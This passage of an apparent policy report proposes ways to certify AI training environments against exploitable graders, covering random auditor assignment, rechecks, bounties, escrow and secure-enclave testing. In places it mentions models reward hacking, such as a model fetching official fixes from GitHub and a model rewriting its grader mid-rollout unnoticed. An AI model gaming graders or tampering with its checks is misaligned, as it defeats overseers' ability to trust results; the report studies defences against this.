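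The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Similarly, honest certificates for environments would change vendors' behaviour only if labs refused bad environments or paid less for them.

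### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the four rules together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that most would be weak alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can still skip the work. Rechecks do little if plants can go on hiring auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

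Two findings offer some evidence on the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect. Auditors at plants in the old system also reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of their readings.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that recheckers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed fee.

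These rules are harder to apply to training environments for two reasons. First, two certifiers may disagree about what counts as an exploit, whereas a college and an auditor who measure the same chimney are measuring the same thing. Rechecks of environments therefore need a shared rule for counting exploits. Second, the law doesn't require vendors to submit audits, so labs would have to pressure them through purchasing decisions. The law did require Gujarat's plants to submit them, and about three in ten plants in the experiment still submitted none in a given year.

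### Drawing lots and pooling fees

Vendors could apply to a clearing house, a neutral office that collects fees and randomly assigns a certifier qualified for the type of environment. Because vendors could not choose their certifier, several certifiers could share the market without any of them gaining business by being lenient. Each would still have less future income to lose than a single certifier would, so random assignment would not remove the temptation to take a bribe.

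The clearing house would have to publish every draw, or a vendor could abandon an audit that was going badly and apply again under another product name. It would also need at least two or three competent certifiers, which do not yet exist. Changing certifiers too often wastes effort, because each new one has to learn how a complex product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to do this kind of learning.

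Before testing, vendors would pay a fixed fee based on the number and length of their tasks. The fee has to cover the work. The 500-task audit priced earlier costs about $94,000, so a certifier who offered it for $20,000 would probably be skipping attempts, much as Gujarat's cheap auditors skipped measurements.

The money could also come from a levy on purchases. If labs spend $1 billion a year on environments, a 0.5% levy would raise $5 million, enough for 53 such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists levies as one possible way to fund outside audits of AI developers' safety and security, along with payments by insurers, regulators' funds and business customers. It recommends none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to direct payment.

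### Rechecking certified tasks

To recheck a certificate, the clearing house would have someone other than the certifier attack a sample of the certified tasks again. The recheck should use both the model the certifier used and a newer one. Running the certifier's model with the same number of attempts tests whether the certifier did the work it reported. Running the newer model tests how well the tasks resist attack now.

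Suppose the clearing house samples 2,000 tasks from a certifier's past audits, which reported exploits on 160 of them. On the other 1,840, the original attacker now finds exploits on 18 tasks (1%) and the newer model finds them on 92 (5%). Chance can explain the original attacker's 1%, but a much higher rate would suggest that the certifier had invented attempts or dismissed real exploits. The newer model's 5% shows how far attackers have improved.

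The clearing house should publish both results as the certifier's miss rate, and it has to define the term. The newer model found exploits on 92 tasks that the certifier had called clean. Those are 5% of the tasks the certifier called clean, but 37% of the 252 tasks now known to be exploitable. A certifier free to choose the definition would always quote the 5%.

The sampling rate determines how strongly rechecks deter false certificates. The table extends the earlier retesting example to other sampling rates, with the same $9 million of future profit at stake and 80% detection rate. The temptations are again the $500,000 bribe and the $1.8 million from keeping a large client.

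| Environments rechecked | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Refuses the bribe? | Fails the large client's bad environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | $360,000 | No | No |
| 10% | 8% | $720,000 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 16% | $1.44 million | Yes | No |
| 30% | 24% | $2.16 million | Yes | Yes |

Even Gujarat's recheck rate of 20% would not make the certifier strict with its largest client. But if a draw assigns certifiers, the client can't take its business elsewhere. That removes the threat in the last column, and a recheck rate of 10% is enough. This is a good reason to adopt the rules together.

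Rechecks can be cheap. Five white-box attempts on each of 100 tasks cost $3,750 at the earlier estimate of $7.50 per attempt. If the clearing house rechecked one certificate in five, the average cost would be $750 per certificate, less than 1% of the price of the audit.

A certifier should lose all its business for inventing results, but not for honestly missing an exploit, since every certifier will miss some. To reduce misses, the clearing house could copy Gujarat's bonuses and pay more to certifiers with lower miss rates, using the same attacker to compare them.

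### Bounties for exploits

The clearing house could also pay outsiders who find new exploits in certified tasks. If each attempt costs $7.50 and the bounty is $2,000, searching pays off only if at least one in about 267 attempts finds an exploit. If many capable people have searched and nobody has claimed the bounty, any remaining exploits are probably rarer than that.

A bounty scheme should pay once for each underlying flaw, or a single bug in a shared grader could earn 500 bounties. The people who built a task should not be able to claim bounties on it, because they could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. The clearing house should judge the claims, because a certifier would have a reason to reject claims against its own work. The clearing house should then deduct the payments from the certifier's later fees.

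A vendor's staff may know about faults that outsiders would not find quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers who reveal what an AI company has hidden from its auditors. Staff could receive a similar bounty for reporting faults that managers discouraged them from recording, like those SkyeSharkie described. They would also need protection from dismissal, because a $2,000 bounty would hardly make up for losing a job.

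### Insurers and accredited laboratories

The electrical engineer William Henry Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. Electric lighting was new and often badly installed, and the insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid for the resulting fires. Manufacturers now pay for certification. Brundage and colleagues report that the UL mark appears on 22 billion products a year.

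Since manufacturers pay, other bodies have to hold the laboratories to account. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of workplace equipment to be approved by a laboratory it recognises, such as UL. To be recognised, a laboratory must show that it can test to particular published standards and is independent of the manufacturers. It must also inspect factories to check that later products match the one it tested. OSHA visits the laboratories, reviews their recognition periodically and can withdraw it. Manufacturers can still choose among the laboratories, but common standards limit how lenient a laboratory can be.

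An accreditation body for environment certifiers could give each candidate a practical exam with a mix of sound and faulty tasks, then publish how many faults the candidate found and how many sound tasks it wrongly flagged. The faults should include both planted ones and real ones that labs discovered during training. The equivalent of a factory inspection would be easy, because a lab can compare the digital fingerprint of the files it receives with the one on the certificate.

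Accreditation is expensive to obtain and maintain, which favours large companies that can spread the cost over many products. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason a few big firms dominate product testing. They add that when testing was voluntary, some manufacturers often went without it, so regulators had to require it.

Insurers would have the same interest in accurate certificates for environments only if they covered the losses from bad training. Such coverage seems some way off, because the damage is hard to trace to one product, and Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits losses from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. For now, labs bear the losses themselves, so a certifier owned by labs would be the closest equivalent to the early UL.

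### What TÜV Rheinland certified

An officially approved certifier may not examine what buyers care about. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was a notified body, with official authority to assess medical devices under European law. It certified breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. According to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before the implants left the market in 2010.

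TÜV certified that the implants conformed to safety rules. But the company maintained that its job was only to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress reported in *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). A patient who saw the certificate would probably have assumed that someone had tested the silicone.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon ordered it to pay damages in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice left the conditions for liability to national law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) expected this to add to the uncertainty.

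France's Supreme Court overturned the 2015 decision in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that TÜV's subcontractor claimed to have checked PIP's records of raw materials. In the court's view, TÜV should therefore have investigated further, and might have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

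The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence used the same argument in February 2021, when it ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that a Paris court rejected many other plaintiffs' claims three months later. The conflicting judgments went back to the Supreme Court, which issued four more decisions in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

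A certifier of environments could make the same mistake by approving a vendor's review process without attacking any tasks. Such a certificate should have a different name from one based on attacks and state that nobody tested the graders. The certifier should also compare records that ought to match. If a vendor claims that engineers spent two hours reviewing each of 10,000 tasks, its payroll should show 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year.

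### Making the certifier pay

The women who sued TÜV had no contract with it. A lab would be in a similar position if the vendor or a clearing house paid for the audit. The audit contract should therefore give every lab that buys the environment the right to bring a claim against the certifier, and should send disputes to an arbitrator, since labs can't wait ten years for a court ruling.

The contract also has to distinguish a false report from a missed exploit. A certifier should compensate the buyer if it reports 10,000 attempts but made only 1,000. It should not have to if it made all 10,000 and missed a rare exploit, because it promised only a search of that size.

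Unlimited liability could drive away good certifiers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less capital than AI developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They favour narrow legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, provided that someone remains liable for any harm.

Suppose the contract limits compensation to ten times the audit fee, or $940,000. If one environment in five is rechecked and rechecks catch 80% of false passes, a false pass has a 16% chance of being caught, so liability adds about $150,000 to its expected cost. That is less than a third of the $500,000 bribe, so limited liability can add to the fear of losing future business but can't replace it.

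### Who could be the certifier

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | No owners who profit from extra certificates | Depends on donors or a few large customers |
| Environment hub | Already hosts the files and can test each new version | Gains from listing more environments |
| Consortium of labs | Its owners suffer if certificates are wrong | Antitrust risk and rivalry between members |
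| Public body | Does not need vendors' business | Slow hiring, lower pay and political pressure |

A nonprofit certifier still has to earn money, and in this market a few companies would provide most of it. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If the four largest vendors each supplied 19% of the fees for environment audits, the certifier would need to earn almost half its total income from other work to bring each vendor's share of that total below 10%.

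Some organisations set stricter limits. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI caps its combined revenue from all for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. A research group with other funding can stay under that cap, but a certifier that did 100 audits a year at the labs' expense would receive $9.4 million from them and need total revenue of at least $94 million to comply.

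Donations reduce this dependence, but critics may then question the donors' motives. In September 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some outside AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. A nonprofit certifier could answer this criticism by publishing a list of its donors and letting outsiders repeat its audits.

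A certifier should not sell repairs to the vendors it audits. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the firm had about twice as much to lose by upsetting its client as it would have had from auditing alone. It also sometimes audited work it had helped design. A certifier can tell a vendor how an exploit works, but another company should fix it.

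Hubs, which are websites that host environments from many developers, are well placed to run basic tests. A hub can run every reference solution when someone uploads a new version and warn all users when a shared component breaks. But a hub that rejects many environments has less to offer its users, and vendors with exclusive contracts have no reason to upload their products. A hub's automatic results would be more useful as a first check than as a certificate.

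A consortium of labs would have the best reasons to find faults, but competition law limits what rivals can decide together. Sharing a test method is relatively safe, but jointly promising to buy only certified environments is much riskier, particularly since labs also build their own environments and so compete with vendors. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. Some of the association's members made competing burners. The US Supreme Court allowed the antitrust claim to proceed.

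To reduce this risk, the consortium should publish its criteria, accept applications from any vendor and let an outsider hear appeals. Each lab should decide for itself whether to require a certificate and whether to follow the earlier suggestion of accepting only certifiers that publish full results. Labs could develop a common report format together, but they would need legal advice before agreeing to reject all other formats.

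A public body could avoid both the vendors' money and the labs' rivalry, but it would struggle to pay enough to hire people who can find exploits in the newest environments. It may be better suited to checking certifiers than to certifying. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the American board that oversees public companies' auditors. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

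The paper's lead author, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years' work, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its donors include charities, employees of AI labs, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI. AVERI does not plan to do audits itself, so it will not depend on fees from the companies it wants audited.

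Audits of AI developers are starting before any such oversight exists. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading labs have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), whose own company sells such assessments, had already asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. If the labs choose and pay these auditors directly, they will repeat the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. A certifier of environments has no established customers or contracts yet, so its founders could build in random assignment, pooled fees and rechecks from the start.

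## Escrow and confidential testing

A certifier would have to ask vendors and labs for things they keep secret. It needs the vendor's graders and reference solutions, since attackers who can read a grader find far more exploits. Ideally it would also search for exploits with the lab's strongest unreleased model and know the lab's training settings, because both affect which exploits turn up in training. But a vendor whose graders and solutions leak has little left to sell, and a lab doesn't want rivals to copy its model or methods.

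The vendor's secrets are easier to share than the lab's. A lab that trains on its own computers will normally need a copy of the graders anyway, so the vendor is mainly hiding them from other vendors and from labs that haven't paid. A confidentiality agreement with the certifier may be enough. Labs are much less willing to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a readable copy of a leading model's weights just so it could keep its test questions secret.

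### How software escrow works

Software buyers have long had a related problem. They usually receive a program in a form that computers can run but people can't read, while the developer keeps the source code that programmers need to repair it. In *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, Raymond compares the program to a restaurant dish and the source code to its recipe. If the restaurant closes, a customer with the recipe can ask another chef to cook the dish. In software escrow, a neutral agent holds the source code and releases it to the buyer if the developer goes out of business.

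1. The developer, the customer and the escrow agent sign a contract. Štorha (2020), in *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*, a master's thesis, recommends this three-party form for custom software. In a simpler form, the developer signs with the agent and adds customers later.
2. The developer deposits the source code, instructions for building the program, and a list of every tool required. It adds each new version as it comes out.
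3. The agent tests the deposit, if someone has paid for testing.
4. The customer requests the code when an event named in the contract occurs. Common ones are bankruptcy, a failure to maintain the software, and a takeover by one of the customer's competitors.
5. The agent notifies the developer. If the developer disputes the request, an arbitrator or a court decides.

VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), written for public bodies in Virginia, puts the usual cost of escrow at $1,000 to $2,000 a year and calls for the agent to test every deposit within 30 days. The first two columns of the table below follow its list of tests, and the third gives a suggested equivalent for training environments.

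| Test | What the agent does | Equivalent for an environment |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Checks that the files open and contain no viruses | Every task has its starting state, grader and reference solution |
| Inventory and analysis | Looks for build instructions and missing components | The deposit includes every outside package the tasks use |
| Compile test | Rebuilds the program from the deposit | The environment starts on a clean computer |
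| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the customer's copy | The rebuilt environment gives the same rewards as the lab's copy |
| Full usability test | Runs the rebuilt program in the customer's setting | A model can complete whole rollouts |

EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists the simplest checks at $295 for a file listing and $1,095 for an engineer's analysis of the deposit. Escode's *Independent Build Verification* describes a full rebuild, which takes more work. A consultant sets up a fresh computer system, builds the program from the deposit and records every fix needed.

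### Incomplete deposits and blocked releases

Escrow deposits often seem to lack something essential. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of deposits sent for analysis were incomplete, and that 38% of those verified had no build instructions. Its earlier press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), puts the incomplete share at 66%. In both, 92% needed further input from the developer.

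Iron Mountain sold verification, so it had an interest in alarming figures. Neither document explains what counts as incomplete, and the FAQ's figures cover only deposits sent in for analysis, which may be worse than average. The true rate of incomplete deposits could be much lower. The problem is still plausible, because a developer's own computer already has the necessary tools, so they may never notice that one is missing from the deposit.

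ASIS's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes a company, Trans World, whose software developer went out of business. Because the escrow agent had verified the deposit, Trans World had everything it needed to rebuild the software.

Getting code released from escrow can be harder than depositing it. According to Štorha, standard contracts require the developer's explicit permission for a release, which lets a failing developer block it. An interview in Escode's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes a rule that favours the customer more, under which the agent asks the developer for contrary instructions and releases the code if none arrive. Under either rule, a determined developer can delay the release. In a 2015 dispute between Amazon and the software company Exari, the escrow contract called for arbitration, but a federal court ruled that the alleged breach concerned the software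 licence and that the dispute belonged in court.

Escrow is also harder to enforce when the developer goes bankrupt, which is the event customers most want protection from. Štorha explains that bankruptcy can freeze claims against the developer, void clauses that take effect because of it, and allow a trustee to sell the software. Raymond describes a 1988 American law that gives licence holders some protection. Congress passed it after a court let a bankrupt company cancel a technology licence. Before the law took effect, lawyers advised customers to make release of the escrowed material depend on the developer failing to provide maintenance instead of on its bankruptcy. In Germany, a customer won a 2005 case because its contract had transferred the rights, subject to a condition, before the developer became insolvent.

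In *Source Code Escrow: An Exercise in Futility?*, Mezrich (2001) argues that escrow may be unnecessary because software has a short life, escrowed code is rarely released, and open-source alternatives are spreading. He also criticises escrow agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity. His point about short life applies even more to training environments. A task loses most of its training value once models usually solve it, so a lab that won an environment's source code after a year in court might no longer want it.

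### What escrow could do for environments

Escrow would therefore be more useful for keeping records of environments than for rescuing them. The most basic record identifies the exact version the certifier examined. The certifier can compute a cryptographic hash (the digital fingerprint described earlier) for each task, list the hashes, and then hash the list. Only this final hash needs to appear on the certificate. The vendor can later prove that a task belonged to the certified set by revealing that task and the list of hashes, while keeping the other tasks secret.

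Short files need extra protection. If a file contains only a whole number below a million, anyone can hash all the possibilities and see which one matches. The certifier should therefore add a long random string to each file before hashing it.

Some parts of an environment can't be deposited. If a grader sends answers to a judging model over the internet, the company running that model can change it without changing the vendor's files or their hash. The deposit could include a set of old answers with their original scores, so anyone can check whether the judge still scores them the same way.

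The escrow agent could also hold the graders and audit logs as evidence. Suppose a lab retests a certified environment and finds exploits that the certifier should have caught. An arbitrator with the original graders and the record of every attempt can see whether the certifier did the work, and whether its reviewers dismissed something they shouldn't have. The audit priced earlier had 12,500 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, the full record would take up only 25 gigabytes. The certifier has to deposit the logs before any dispute begins, because otherwise it could edit them.

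Some labs will also want the traditional protection against a vendor's failure, because a lab that uses a hosted environment, or can't modify its copy, could lose the ability to repair it. The contract could release the source code if the vendor closes or leaves a confirmed exploit unrepaired for 30 days. It could also cover takeovers. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that the data vendor Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up, in July 2026. ASIS put the typical cost of escrow and verification at just under 5% of the cost of the code, or nearly $15,000 for a $300,000 replica of Slack.

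The tests in the table above don't measure quality. A grader that gives full reward to an empty answer would pass all of them if its files were complete and it rebuilt perfectly, because the rebuilt copy would give the same wrong rewards as the original. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a "verified" deposit, and a buyer might take this to mean that someone had checked the graders for exploits.

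### Hidden graders and sealed rooms

An auditor could keep the vendor's graders on its own computers while a lab attacked the tasks with its unreleased model and submitted the finished answers. The lab would get scores without seeing the graders, and the auditor would never receive the model's weights. This works best when the answer is a file or a code change. If the task takes place step by step in a simulated workplace, the lab's model has to operate software on the auditor's computers, where the auditor can watch every action.

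The auditor would also see the model's answers, and a rival that obtained enough of them could train its own model to imitate them. Scores also reveal some of how the grader works. If the grader accepts numbers within a hidden tolerance, each pass or fail can halve the range in which the tolerance might lie, so ten well-chosen submissions can narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The auditor can limit this leakage by reporting only totals for many tasks, but the lab then learns less about individual faults.

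Grant agencies have a similar reason to hide their scoring. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), applicants who saw the rubric or the model's weights could game the evaluation, and an agency may also want to hide its rubric from an outside company that supplies the model. The second concern also applies to environments. A vendor's judging model receives the rubric every time it scores an answer, and the company that supplies that model may also be a lab that competes with the vendor's customers.

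In the opposite arrangement, the lab would do the testing. It would copy the environment into a computer system with no outside connection, use its unreleased model to look for exploits, release only a score and erase the files. The model and its answers would stay inside the lab, but the vendor would have to trust the lab not to keep a copy of the environment. The certifier would also have to trust the score. A lab could have a reason to report too many exploits to negotiate a lower price, or too few so that its rivals train on a bad environment.

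A score alone is also hard to interpret, because some passing answers may be correct fixes, as in Rajan's tests. Comparison scripts can run inside the sealed system, but someone still has to read the doubtful cases. The lab must either admit an outside reviewer or let its own staff decide.

The lab can keep its training settings secret under any of these arrangements. Once the certifier tells the lab which exploits it found, the lab can privately estimate how quickly its own training would spread them, for instance with a simulator like SimHack.

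### Secure hardware in 2025 and 2026

Special hardware can reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's operator can't read them. The chip also uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Both sides can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program will receive their data before they send it.

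In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used enclaves to run safety tests on a small Llama model. Their system publishes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test data and the audit program. A similar record for an environment audit would make it much harder for a certifier to run 1,000 attempts and claim to have run 10,000.

Their prototype was too slow for this purpose. The enclave couldn't use a graphics chip, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times as much as the ordinary graphics chip they used for comparison. At that speed, a 500,000-token rollout, the length assumed earlier, would take about three days. The researchers expected enclaves with graphics chips to cut the overhead greatly.

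By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had used such a chip to test a commercial model. Their procedure works as follows.

1. One side starts an enclave on a rented machine. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special control.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that fits the other's.
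4. Each side uploads its real material and code, and may black out secret parts of the code. A tool checks that these parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
5. Both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the people they have chosen receive the result.

In the pilot, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the industry group MLCommons supplied unpublished prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, the auditing institute described earlier, judged the answers. This was a large advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues give the computing overhead as less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle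 than computing.

The protection had gaps. Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions, because rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the model, rented out the machine, and signed and verified the attestation. The method is meant to protect secrets unless the cloud company and the chipmaker collude, but here the benchmark's owners had to trust Google much more than that, even though it was the company they most needed to keep the prompts from.

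The hardware is another weak point. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves. They also passed Nvidia's security check without Nvidia's protection in place. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so the machine should be somewhere that neither the vendor nor the lab controls.

Environments would be harder to seal off than a list of prompts. A single rollout may involve a browser, a database and commands the model writes as it goes, so it is difficult to approve every function in advance. The most capable models also need many chips, while the pilot used one. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But they also explain that the chip hashes software as it loads, and someone who can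 log in afterwards could still change it. A model that rewrites its grader halfway through a rollout might therefore go unnoticed.

### The certifier as a target

A certifier would hold many vendors' graders and solutions, along with a list of unfixed exploits. If it audited 100 environments of 500 tasks each, it would have the answers to 50,000 tasks. Replacing those tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $10 million to $100 million. At $94,000 per audit, the certifier would have earned $9.4 million, so it probably couldn't compensate everyone after a leak.

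A leak would spoil the tasks for every buyer. If the solutions reached the public web, they could end up in labs' training data, as already happens with benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. A model that has memorised a solution passes on every rollout and learns nothing from the task. Leaked exploits could do more harm, because a model with internet access during training might look them up, just as General Reasoning's model fetched official fixes from GitHub.

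Mercor, a training-data supplier whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a serious breach in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code. According to unconfirmed reports, the stolen data may have included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

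The breach was more worrying because Mercor supplied several labs. The Next Web (2026) points out that it may have exposed those labs' methods for selecting and labelling data, which rivals would find harder to replicate than a dataset. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Dina reports that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Investors evidently didn't expect the breach to stop Mercor's growth, so fear of losing business may not make a certifier spend enough on security.

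A certifier that tests environments by attacking them with models from several labs is likely to use a library such as LiteLLM. The samples that Lapsus$ published also appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets, and a certifier's staff would probably discuss unrepaired exploits in both. Securing the graders would be of little use if an intruder could read a description of every exploit in the company chat.

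Customers can also lose trust in a shared supplier without a breach. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is seeking more customers in Asia, including Chinese AI developers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive rejected accusations that it was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Competitors have an obvious motive to criticise it, but a certifier that worked for rival labs would face the same suspicion. The certifier should at least tell customers whom it works for and keep its staff from moving directly between rival labs' projects.

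The certifier can best protect confidential material by keeping less of it. After an audit, it could delete its working copies and leave one encrypted archive with an escrow agent as evidence. It could split the key among the vendor, the agent and an arbitrator so that any two could open the archive. The vendor then couldn't block a dispute by refusing to cooperate, and anyone who broke into the certifier's systems would find no graders from past audits. The list of unrepaired exploits can't go into the archive, because vendors and buyers need it, but the certifier can keep it short by suspending any certificate whose vendor misses a repair deadline.
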